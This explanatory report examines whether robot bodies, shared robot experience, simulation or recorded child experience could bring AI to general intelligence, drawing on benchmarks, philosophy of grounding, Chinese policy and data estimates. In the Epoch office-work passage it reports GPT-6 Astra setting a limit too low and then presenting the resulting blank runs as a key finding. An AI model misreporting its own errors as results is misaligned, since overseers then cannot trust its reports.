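# Whether robot bodies, shared robot experience or living tissue could bring AI to general intelligence

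## The gap between present AI and general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine's ability to learn and perform the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Some definitions add physical tasks. Today's strongest AI systems are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and images and then practise on software, mathematics and other problems with checkable answers. People spend years handling objects and moving around before they learn to read, and they keep learning as adults at work and at home. Some researchers think this difference explains much of what AI still does badly, and that giving a system experience closer to a person's, through a robot body or some substitute for one, would bring it nearer to general intelligence. Others expect training on text, images and software to be enough.

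### What counts as general intelligence

Part of the disagreement is over what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To score AI systems against this definition, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They draw ten components from it: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each component counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that reaches 100% qualifies as AGI.

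Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They keep a few abilities related to bodily skill, such as reaction time, memory for places and accuracy with a mouse pointer. A machine that could not pick up a mug could still, in principle, score 100%.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this kind of definition. It responds to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AGI should manage pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. The paper objects that "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude physical ones like locomotion, so the definition is not general at all. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead of comparing it with humans. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of machine reasoning, also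 puts learning first but keeps the human comparison. It defines AGI as an artificial system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

Whether a system that drafts contracts and proves theorems but cannot load a dishwasher is generally intelligent depends on the definition. Under the cognitive definitions, the dishwasher is irrelevant. If physical tasks count, the system fails. If learning is what matters, the answer depends on how much practice the system would need to do the job, which nobody can determine from a list of what it does today.

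*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review that sorts AGI definitions into families, points out that the test-based definition also leaves unclear whether good answers to prompts are enough or a system must act on its own initiative. A household robot that needs an instruction for each plate it loads into the dishwasher is much less useful than one that sees the dirty plates and loads them unprompted.

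### What AI does well in late 2026, and where it falls short

Digital work is the natural place to look first, since it requires no body beyond the screen, keyboard and files that present systems already have. For the best-known measure, the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis, buying most of them from the professionals who had done them. An AI agent gets each project's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

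In October 2025 the best agent produced work that a paying client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, a model by the AI company Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3% in November for the model's successor, Fable 5.2. The rate has risen very fast, but the best system still falls short of that standard on more than half of the projects.

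The failures are odd. Asked to redesign a bathroom from a floor plan, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful at jobs that take people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which skilled professionals do quickly.

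Leading AI models also fall short in office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where the three work, and graded the results by the standard for staff. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and worse on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 makes basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped them from the test and now partly automates them. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the employee standard.

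None of this involves the physical world. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed physical labour, even local photography, so a score of 100% on their index would not settle the dishwasher question. Anthropic does report one physical measure alongside the digital ones, a set of simulated robot tasks called RoboDojo Sim, which the company ran itself.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | RoboDojo Sim |
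|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 39.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 27.6% |

The columns use different measures, so they don't show that Fable 5.2 is better at robot tasks than at desk work. Comparing its robot scores with its other abilities is more informative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release, the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Very few people alive could follow that proof, while almost any adult can load a dishwasher. Yet the model still loses about a third of the marks on robot tasks, even in a simulator that leaves out difficulties such as wet or breakable objects.

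In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now usually called Moravec's paradox. He observed that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to play checkers or do an intelligence test at an adult's level, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to people because their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. The table shows that AI is now improving at the harder skills too, whatever the cause. The robot score more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic sells for coding and finance.

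### How a robot learns to load a dishwasher

A robot that loads a dishwasher runs a policy, which is a learned function from what the robot senses to what it does next. The policy takes in a camera image of the rack, the positions of the joints and perhaps a written instruction, and outputs a small movement, such as closing the gripper or shifting the wrist to the left. The robot makes that movement, senses again and repeats the cycle, often many times a second, until it has put the mug in the rack or dropped it.

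There are two main ways to train such a policy. In imitation learning, a person shows the robot what to do, often by driving it remotely through a few hundred loads. Training then adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded movements from the recorded images. This works well as long as events resemble the recordings. But a good demonstrator seldom drops a mug, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover when one slips. A small error can therefore put the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover.

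In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from its own attempts. The designers choose a reward, such as one point for a mug that stands upright in the rack and nothing for any other outcome, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. A policy can learn this way to recover from mistakes in ways that no person demonstrated. This takes many attempts, most of which fail at first, and in a real kitchen a person has to clean up after the failures.

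Transfer is improvement on one task, in one place or with one body that comes from experience with another. For example, practice loading one dishwasher might help a robot load a neighbour's model, or help a robot with a different hand. The case for reaching general intelligence through robots depends on much wider transfer. Loading dishwashers and doing thousands of other physical jobs would have to improve a system at very different tasks, such as planning a journey or working out why a machine has jammed.

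Grounding is the link between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for. A language model learns the word "fragile" from sentences about things like mugs. A robot that has cracked a mug can connect the word with how hard it gripped and the sound of the crack. People have long disagreed about whether text alone is enough for understanding, and whether the robot's kind of grounding requires a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, think a digital environment could provide that grounding.

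### Three gaps that people run together

When someone says that AI "lacks real-world experience", they may mean that it falls short in physical skill, learning from little data or continual learning. These are separate shortcomings, and a system could overcome one without overcoming the others.

Physical skill is the clearest gap. A robot in a kitchen has to see a wet glass behind a pan, grasp it without crushing it and turn it the right way up. People have written a great deal about kitchens but almost nothing about how hard to squeeze a glass, because nobody needs to be told. A model that learns from text therefore has little information about how hard to grip.

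Learning from little data means mastering something new after few examples or attempts. A guest can work out the racks of an unfamiliar dishwasher in a minute. AI improved abruptly at this kind of learning in 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a collection of small, unfamiliar games in which the player must explore, work out the goal and then reach it. Research & Development World reported that earlier models scored 0.5% or less. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It did this by reducing each game to a few logical rules, in a shorthand it invented, and using them to plan.

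The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher score. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as human learning efficiency, declined to make that claim because its games are bounded and deterministic, so the same move in the same state always has the same effect. That seems right, since a kitchen has no fixed list of rules to discover and a plate does not slide the same way twice. The count of actions also covers only the last stretch of learning. GPT-6 Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the human players had decades of life behind them. Still, the result shows that a model without a childhood can learn a small new world in as few actions as a person, so slow learning is not a fixed property of systems trained on text.

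Continual learning means acquiring new skills during use without losing old ones. In the 2025 scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 got 27% overall and GPT-5 got 57%, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The tests of memory storage include recalling the gist of a story later and continuing to follow a user's correction without being reminded. Those models are out of date, and newer ones work for days with the help of notes and summaries. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores indicate how much such aids matter, since the same model gained 37 points from a better way of carrying its earlier reasoning forward.

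Whether notes count as learning again depends on the definition. They would count for Ma and Narayanan, who say an agent learns from experience if it changes its "internal or external states" in pursuit of a goal, because a file is an external state. A household robot could note that a family keeps its bowls on the left, but it could hardly write down the feel of a good grip. That knowledge is stored in the numerical weights of the robot's policy, and when engineers retrain those weights on a new skill, they can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

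More experience of the world would help with some of these gaps much more than others. It is most likely to improve physical skill, where what is missing is largely data about contact, force and failure. It might also help a system learn from little data, by giving it better expectations about new situations so that it needs fewer attempts, but GPT-6 Astra got a long way in its games without such experience. Continual learning seems to be a different sort of problem, because it depends on how a system stores what happens to it. Training a robot on a million more hours of kitchen video before it leaves the factory would not help it remember on Friday what it learned on Tuesday, although putting the robot to work does make this defect hard to ignore.

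### Five routes to experience

Proposals for supplying the experience fall into five groups, which differ in how much the machine does for itself.

- **Recordings of human life.** Cameras and microphones, some of them on the heads of adults or small children, capture what a person sees and hears, and a model trains on the result without acting at all.
- **Robot bodies.** A machine with sensors and limbs acts in real rooms, and its policy learns from demonstrations and from the consequences of its own movements.
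- **Robot fleets.** Many robots send their experience to one shared policy, which goes back to all of them, so that a mug dropped in one kitchen can be a lesson in every other.
- **Simulated worlds.** A robot or a virtual character practises inside software that imitates physics, in thousands of copies at once and with no crockery at risk.
- **Living neurons or tissue.** Researchers grow nerve cells on electrodes and connect them to a real or simulated body, in the hope that living material learns in ways that silicon does not.

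Governments as well as laboratories have taken sides on this. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents China's support for "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, drones and other physical machines, for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. The paper contrasts China's readiness to try several paths with the United States' preference for large models.

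## Whether understanding the world requires a body

China's support for embodied AI rests partly on an old claim that a mind with no contact with the world would have nothing to think about. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) traces the dispute to Plato, who believed that people can think about ideal forms before they have senses or a body, and Thomas Aquinas, who held that nothing gets into the intellect except through the senses. AI researchers now have a similar dispute over whether general intelligence requires a body or only grounding, meaning contact with the world, which software could supply. Chalmers thinks a mind could do a good deal of thinking without either.

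### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry explains one string of characters with other strings, whose own entries lead to still more. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages from material not much better than this, but unlike Harnad's learner, they already spoke a language and knew what sort of things people write about.

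Harnad had in mind symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates tokens according to explicit rules. His argument about such programs has four steps:

1. The rules operate on the shapes of the tokens and make no use of what the tokens mean.
2. Defining a token by means of other tokens leads only to more tokens.
3. Nothing inside the program therefore gives its tokens meaning. The people who read the output supply it.
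4. For the tokens to mean something to the program itself, at least some of them must connect to something other than tokens.

This is the symbol grounding problem, and Harnad proposed solving it by connecting words to things through the senses. A system would first keep copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the many shapes a horse can cast on the retina. These copies would be enough to tell two horses apart. The system would then learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to those features. Once it had learned words such as "horse" and "stripes" this way, it could learn others from descriptions, such as "zebra" from "a horse with stripes".

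Harnad's argument only partly supports the case for robots, though people often cite it for that purpose. It requires sensors, and Harnad mentions a "history of behavioral interactions" with objects, but none of the four steps requires limbs. The argument also doesn't apply directly to language models, because Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems. He suggested using them to learn the features that pick out a horse. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that his problem concerned only symbolic AI. Still, a network trained only on text is in much the same position as the dictionary learner, since it receives only strings and the order they come in. Chalmers cites a 2020 version of the objection by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot connect its utterances to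 the world.

### The case for a body

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that researchers should build complete creatures, however simple, that cope with the real world, and then add abilities step by step. Conventional robots of the time built an internal description of their surroundings and reasoned about it before moving. Brooks's robots had no such description and instead ran several simple behaviours side by side, each connecting sensing directly to action. One behaviour might steer a robot away from obstacles while another kept it wandering. The robots got around ordinary offices without supervision.

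Rodney Brooks's robots showed that a machine can behave sensibly in an office without a central model of it. He also expected planning and language to grow out of such behaviours eventually, but so far they have not. The AI systems that now plan and converse learned to do so mainly from text.

More recent arguments for a body start from what language models lack. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that a system needs a body to reach AGI. They also argue that it needs one to convince people that it has done so, because no agreed test exists and people would not believe in a system that had never succeeded in the real world. This second claim could be true even if a body added nothing to intelligence.

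Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* that language models learn from a fixed dataset chosen by engineers, so they learn which things occur together but not which cause which. A system that acts can push something and see what happens, and it can seek information it lacks. Paolo and colleagues would keep the language model as one component, comparable to the expectations a newborn is born with, and add perception, action, memory and continual learning.

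People who argue that understanding requires a body take their main experimental evidence from a 1963 study of kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein. The kittens worked in pairs on a carousel. Both saw the same things, but one controlled the movement while the other could only watch. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. This is good evidence that vision develops through action, but the passive kitten had a body too. It lacked control over what it saw next, which a software environment can give an AI system.

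*NeuroAI and Beyond* grew out of an August 2025 workshop on what neuroscience and AI can learn from each other. In it, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though not necessarily sufficient. They reason as follows:

1. Every agent that people agree is intelligent has a body.
2. If intelligence means behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, many animals have it.
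3. The complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous, through evolution, with the more advanced behaviour of humans.
4. So general intelligence probably depends on what these creatures share, which includes a body.

They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and suspect that embodiment is what would make it "actual".

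The first premise is true, but every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells, and the examples alone do not show which shared features matter. Ma and Narayanan make the same objection, arguing that even though all existing intelligent agents are organisms, it does not follow that an intelligent agent must be one. The second premise builds survival and reproduction into the definition of intelligence, which favours bodies from the outset.

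These researchers define a body broadly. For Fellous and colleagues, an embodied system may be physical, biological or simulated, as long as it senses its environment, acts on it and keeps an identity over time. Paolo and colleagues include a network router that learns from the traffic it handles. They would also include a future language model that adapted to its own user, as a body of sorts in a world of symbols. By that standard, a coding agent that runs programs, reads the error messages and remembers them next week meets most of the requirements for having a body. Much of the disagreement between these researchers and people who want grounding without embodiment is therefore about what "embodiment" means.

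### Grounding in software

*Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, accepted his goal of building complete agents in real environments but argued that the agents need not be robots. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them take less money and expertise than experiments with robots.

Ma and Narayanan have since turned this into a general argument. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, so an agent in a simulated world does not have it. Their argument runs:

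1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. Prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone.
3. Motivation and learning from experience do need grounding. The agent has to tell better situations from worse ones, and nothing in a string of symbols ranks one above another.
4. Understanding causes needs interaction with an environment that follows consistent rules.
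5. A digital environment can provide both the ranking and the rules.
6. So intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

In one thought experiment, a language model with tools and files for memory must earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It could sell code fixes, compare what each line of work pays and drop the worse ones, using its bank balance to judge its progress. A cooperative human transfers the money, verifies accounts and gets past the checks that websites use to keep bots out, but has no say in the plan. People who think bodies matter could fairly object that the agent still relies on a human body for those steps.

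Two concessions by Ma and Narayanan weaken their conclusion for anyone choosing between routes to AGI. They grant that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That reply works only if AGI is defined by cognitive tasks and not physical ones. They also expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because it is so hard to build a digital environment as rich and consistent as the real world. Using a body might therefore be the faster route to AGI even if it is unnecessary in theory.

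In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the leading reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton focus less on bodies than on where a system's feedback comes from. They argue that AI has nearly used up the human data that can still improve a strong system, and that imitation cannot take a system beyond what people already know. They conclude that new knowledge has to come from the system's own interaction with an environment.

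The feedback must be what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, a signal of what an action led to. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, the system learns what the expert expects of cakes, whereas it learns about cakes themselves if somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it was good. With expert scoring, the system can never discover a recipe whose advantages the expert can't recognise on paper.

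They support this with a thought experiment. A system trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Imitation alone would have left the earlier system with the mistakes of its time, because people moved from spirits to mechanics by running experiments and revising their theories.

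None of this requires the system to have its own body. Silver and Sutton describe agents that act through code and ordinary computer screens, read environmental sensors, steer a telescope or direct a robotic arm in a laboratory. Such an agent uses the arm as a tool. Their claim is also narrower than a claim about AGI. They accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but say that experience is needed to exceed human ability.

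Silver and Sutton also caution anyone who hopes to do everything in software that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered chess, Go and video games through enormous amounts of simulated practice, but did not go on to master real-world problems. Unlike a game, which has a clear winner, a business has many goals at once, most of them vague. Silver and Sutton propose letting a user state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, which a neural network would turn into a mixture of measurable signals like heart rate, sleep and steps. It is unclear how well that would work beyond a few tidy examples.

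### What text alone can teach

Chalmers goes after a short argument that he finds behind much criticism of language models:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. So language models do not genuinely think.

Chalmers rejects the second premise. In the eleventh century Avicenna imagined a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who perceives nothing and still knows that he exists. That man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything. It might begin with arithmetic and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a thinker seems conceivable, and Chalmers takes it to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why thinking must involve sensing. He considers several possible reasons, including theories that all concepts are partly sensory and theories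 that all thinking involves the body. In each case he finds it plausible that some thinking works this way, but much less plausible that all of it does.

An argument from what people can conceive can show only what is possible in principle. It doesn't show how to build such a mind, or whether a camera would make that easier. Chalmers claims only to have removed one objection to the idea that language models can think, without having shown that they do.

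He also argues that a pure thinker could not fully grasp concepts such as red, loud, painful, walking or dancing. It might know geometry as mathematics but lack the idea of space that people get from looking around. Adding language would fill some of these gaps. For example, a system that has never met Barack Obama can refer to him by picking up the name from people who use it, as most people do.

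A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in space. They can use these positions to check how much text conveys about the sensory world. If orange lies between red and yellow and far from blue, the model has recovered part of the structure of colour. Chalmers reports that work by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggests that models trained on text about colours and spatial directions arrange those colours and directions in nearly the same pattern as models also trained on images. According to Ma and Narayanan, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark likewise found in 2024 that language models learn internal representations of space and time.

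Harnad asked for more than a correct pattern. A model could have every distance between colours right and still have nothing that connects the pattern to light, like someone with an accurate map who does not know where on it they are. But that person needs only a landmark or two. Chalmers mentions evidence that researchers can adapt a text model's representations for embodied action with brief extra training. If that holds widely, grounding could come late and with little extra training, reversing the order that Harnad and Brooks had in mind.

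Chalmers also notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standardised tests, such as law exams, as the version that could process images. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since being able to process images would help very little on a written law exam.

Spinelli and Martins (2026) tested this question with a physical robot in *Embodied GPT-5.1*. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. They describe the model as having no training in robot control or simulated worlds. After each move, the robot sent back a picture and the model chose the next command, such as driving forward for two seconds or turning left by ten degrees. When the task was to find a toy penguin and touch it, the model succeeded in four of five trials. In the other, the robot got stuck against a table leg that it couldn't feel. When the task was to knock the penguin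 over, the model succeeded twice, found the penguin but failed to topple it once, and twice failed to find it.

In one run the robot drove so far forward that the toy penguin left the picture. The model inferred that the toy was now to the left and turned the robot that way. A few moves later it lost the penguin again, mistook another one in the background for its target and drove toward it.

Although ten trials with one robot are very few and GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, the trials are enough to refute the claim that a system must learn in a body before it can act sensibly through one. They don't refute Spiegel's prediction in *AGI is Not Multimodal* that adding images and sound to existing models will not soon let them plan movement as well as people do. GPT-5.1 often approached the penguin in a spiral because it drove forward before it had finished turning. It also avoided most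 of the difficulty of controlling a body, since the robot's electronics ran the motors and the task involved no grasping.

### People who grow up without sight or much movement

Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, a post Isaac Newton had held, and his lectures included optics. His career shows that a person can understand space, and even the behaviour of light, without being able to see. Saunderson had sight for about a year, but people blind from birth also learn to speak, read and reason, and they can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue.

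Saunderson's case is compatible with Harnad's argument, which requires sensory connections of some kind, because Saunderson could hear and touch. It is also compatible with Chalmers's more modest point that some concepts depend on a particular sense. On his account, a blind lecturer can know everything in the textbook about red light and still lack part of the concept of red.

Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing before she was two, but Chalmers points out that she still had touch, smell, taste and the senses of her body's own position and state. Her case therefore doesn't prove that thought needs no senses, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Chalmers knows of no one who has lived from birth without any working sense, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never learn to think. So the claim that human thought requires some sensing at some time has not been refuted.

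The claim about movement has weaker support. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, often from infancy. Children with its intermediate form can usually sit but never walk unaided, and their intelligence is typically normal. They miss much of the crawling, climbing and carrying that supporters of embodiment regard as the foundation of thought. If the kitten experiment applied to intelligence in general and not only to vision, we would expect these children to have serious difficulty reasoning.

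But unlike passengers on a carousel, they choose where to look, have some use of their hands and, once they can talk, get a great deal done by asking other people. The disease refutes the idea that intelligence needs a wide range of bodily skill, but not the idea that a developing mind needs some way to affect what happens to it next, which is close to what Silver and Sutton want for machines.

Human cases cannot settle whether every possible mind needs a body, because every human has one. Human brains also evolved in ancestors who moved around and handled things, so a child who cannot walk may inherit some of what other children practise. A language model has a different kind of inheritance because it is trained on text written by people with bodies. Both cases are compatible with a very weak version of the claim that understanding requires a body, which is that somebody must have had the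 experience at some point. That version is probably true of all present AI, but it is not a reason to build a robot.

### Mathematics without a body

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue that the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, require embodiment, along with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. They attribute the limits of current chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness.

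Mathematics is a good test of this because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who or what produced it. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trying steps in a formal proof system, software that accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. By late 2026, AI systems without bodies had proved major theorems that mathematicians had left open.

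These results refute the claim that the highest intellectual achievements require a body, at least in mathematics. Symphonies and theories of physics may be different, but Pothos and Widdows now need to explain why they would be. The results also count against Tan and Jaiswal's view that people would find no language-only system convincing, because a proof that passes a mechanical check is convincing without any demonstration in the physical world. However, such a proof convinces people only about mathematics, and Tan and Jaiswal were asking what would convince people about everything.

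The new theorems don't refute Harnad's position. A formal proof is a string of tokens that a program checks by shape alone, which is what his four steps describe. He never denied that such systems could do impressive work, only that their symbols would mean anything to the systems themselves. Someone who agrees with him can accept every new theorem and still maintain that the machine understood none of them. The dispute is then no longer about what AI can do. A system that could perform every cognitive task would count as AGI under a definition based on performance, even if it lacked meaning in Harnad's sense.

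AlphaProof's results favour Silver and Sutton's position. AlphaProof learned mostly from its own attempts, which the proof system checked without relying on any expert's taste. Mathematics is therefore one of the best examples in favour of the view that intelligence needs interaction with something that can prove it wrong.

Mathematics is also the subject in which a body should matter least, which is why Chalmers chose arithmetic as the first thing a pure thinker might think about. He cites psychological evidence suggesting that people's mathematical concepts do not depend on particular senses. AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence about physical skill, where the relevant facts are hard to write down. Everything AI has done in mathematics is consistent with the claim that physical skill requires physical experience, from the system's own body or somebody else's.

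### The argument in Chinese policy

The claim that general intelligence requires a body has influential supporters in China. Hannas and colleagues collected statements from the country's leading AI scientists in a December 2025 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The roboticists Lu Cewu and Wang He call large models' lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". But Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists models built on big data, embodied models and brain emulation as three separate paths, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming expects that a language model can serve as the robot's brain.

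Chinese officials have been turning such views into policy since at least May 2023, when Beijing's city government listed embodied intelligence among the new paths in general AI that it wanted researchers to explore. In October 2024 China's National Library of Standards issued a guide to grading embodied intelligence in which the top grade, G5, is AGI. The premier's annual report to the legislature included embodied intelligence for the first time in March 2025, and that October the Communist Party's Central Committee put it on a short list of technologies to develop faster. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 embodied robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).

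The grading guide treats AGI as the last stage of embodied intelligence, which implies that AGI requires embodiment, a claim philosophers dispute. But the Chinese term covers virtual as well as physical embodiment. A plan from Beijing's Haidian district, where many AI companies have offices, defines it as real-time interaction with a physical or virtual environment. Much of what Ma and Narayanan would call grounding without a body could therefore qualify for support.

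China wants the robots for its factories whether or not the theory is right, so it is hard to treat the spending as evidence of what Chinese planners believe about AGI. Hannas and colleagues caution that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that outsiders can't yet tell how much of this research will bring AGI closer and how much will just make robots more useful. They also find it hard to establish how well Chinese systems trained in simulation perform in the real world, and they recommend that the United States and its allies test the published claims themselves.

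## What a child experiences and what models learn from recordings of it

An AI could also learn from a toddler's experience, recorded by a camera on the child's head, with no robot to build or repair. How far this can go depends on how much a child experiences that text leaves out, and how much of that the camera captures.

### LeCun's estimate

The best-known argument that children have better data than language models is a piece of arithmetic by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent 12 years at Meta and left to found AMI, a company that builds models of the physical world. He repeated it on stage in Paris, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports. The working is as follows:

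1. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or 58 million seconds.
2. About two million nerve fibres lead from the eyes to the brain, a million from each eye.
3. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second.
4. Over 58 million seconds this comes to about 115 terabytes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes.

LeCun estimates that all the text on the internet also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At 0.24 tokens per byte, the ratio that *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) uses for ordinary prose, that is about 133 terabytes, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as a current language model.

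LeCun used to claim a much bigger lead for the child. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* gives his earlier figures as 20 megabytes a second for the child and only 20 terabytes for the text. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records his conclusion at the time that a child has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. He has since cut the child's rate, and therefore the total bytes, by a factor of ten, and the amount of text has grown.

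The rate per fibre is the least certain number in the calculation. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites measurements of 13 to 21 bits a second, or about two bytes, for the corresponding cells in guinea pigs. Using that rate would double LeCun's current total. But *The restless brain* gives only a million bits a second for the whole signal leaving the retina. It gives 10,000 for what reaches the first stage of the visual cortex, a rate at which the visual data from a child's first four years would fit on a phone.

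### How much of it is information

Bytes are a poor measure of information because both video and text are repetitive. Two neighbouring frames from a film of a kitchen are nearly identical, so the second adds very little. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the information in English at about one bit per character, an eighth of the space a character usually takes up. At that rate, DeepSeek's text shrinks to about 17 terabytes. High-definition video streams at about 5 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024), so 16,000 hours of it would fill 36 terabytes. The child's total is then about twice DeepSeek's, but the estimate is too rough for that difference to be meaningful.

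LeCun concedes that video is redundant but replies, according to Le's notes, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this kind of training, the model predicts a hidden part of the data from the visible part, which it can do only if the visible part contains clues to the hidden part. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) supports the reply with head-camera pictures of infants' meals. Infants see the same few household objects over and over, and the paper argues that this repetition helps them recognise new examples from little data. Seeing one cup from many angles teaches a child how a cup's appearance changes as it turns.

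Zheng and Meister would cut the child's total much further. They measured how fast people can turn what they perceive into choices. An expert typist produces ten bits a second, typing ten characters of about one bit each. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded takes in its arrangement at about 12 bits a second, and a record holder at memorising binary digits takes in five. Yet the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. At ten bits a second, a child would get 72 megabytes from four years, about as much data as two minutes of streamed video.

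| What one counts | Total by age four |
|---|---|
| LeCun's earlier rate, 20 megabytes a second | 1,150 terabytes |
| LeCun's current rate, 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes |
| Signal leaving the retina, in *The restless brain* | 7 terabytes |
| Signal reaching the visual cortex, in *The restless brain* | 72 gigabytes |
| Zheng and Meister's rate for behaviour, 10 bits a second | 72 megabytes |
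| *DeepSeek V4's training text, for comparison* | *133 terabytes* |

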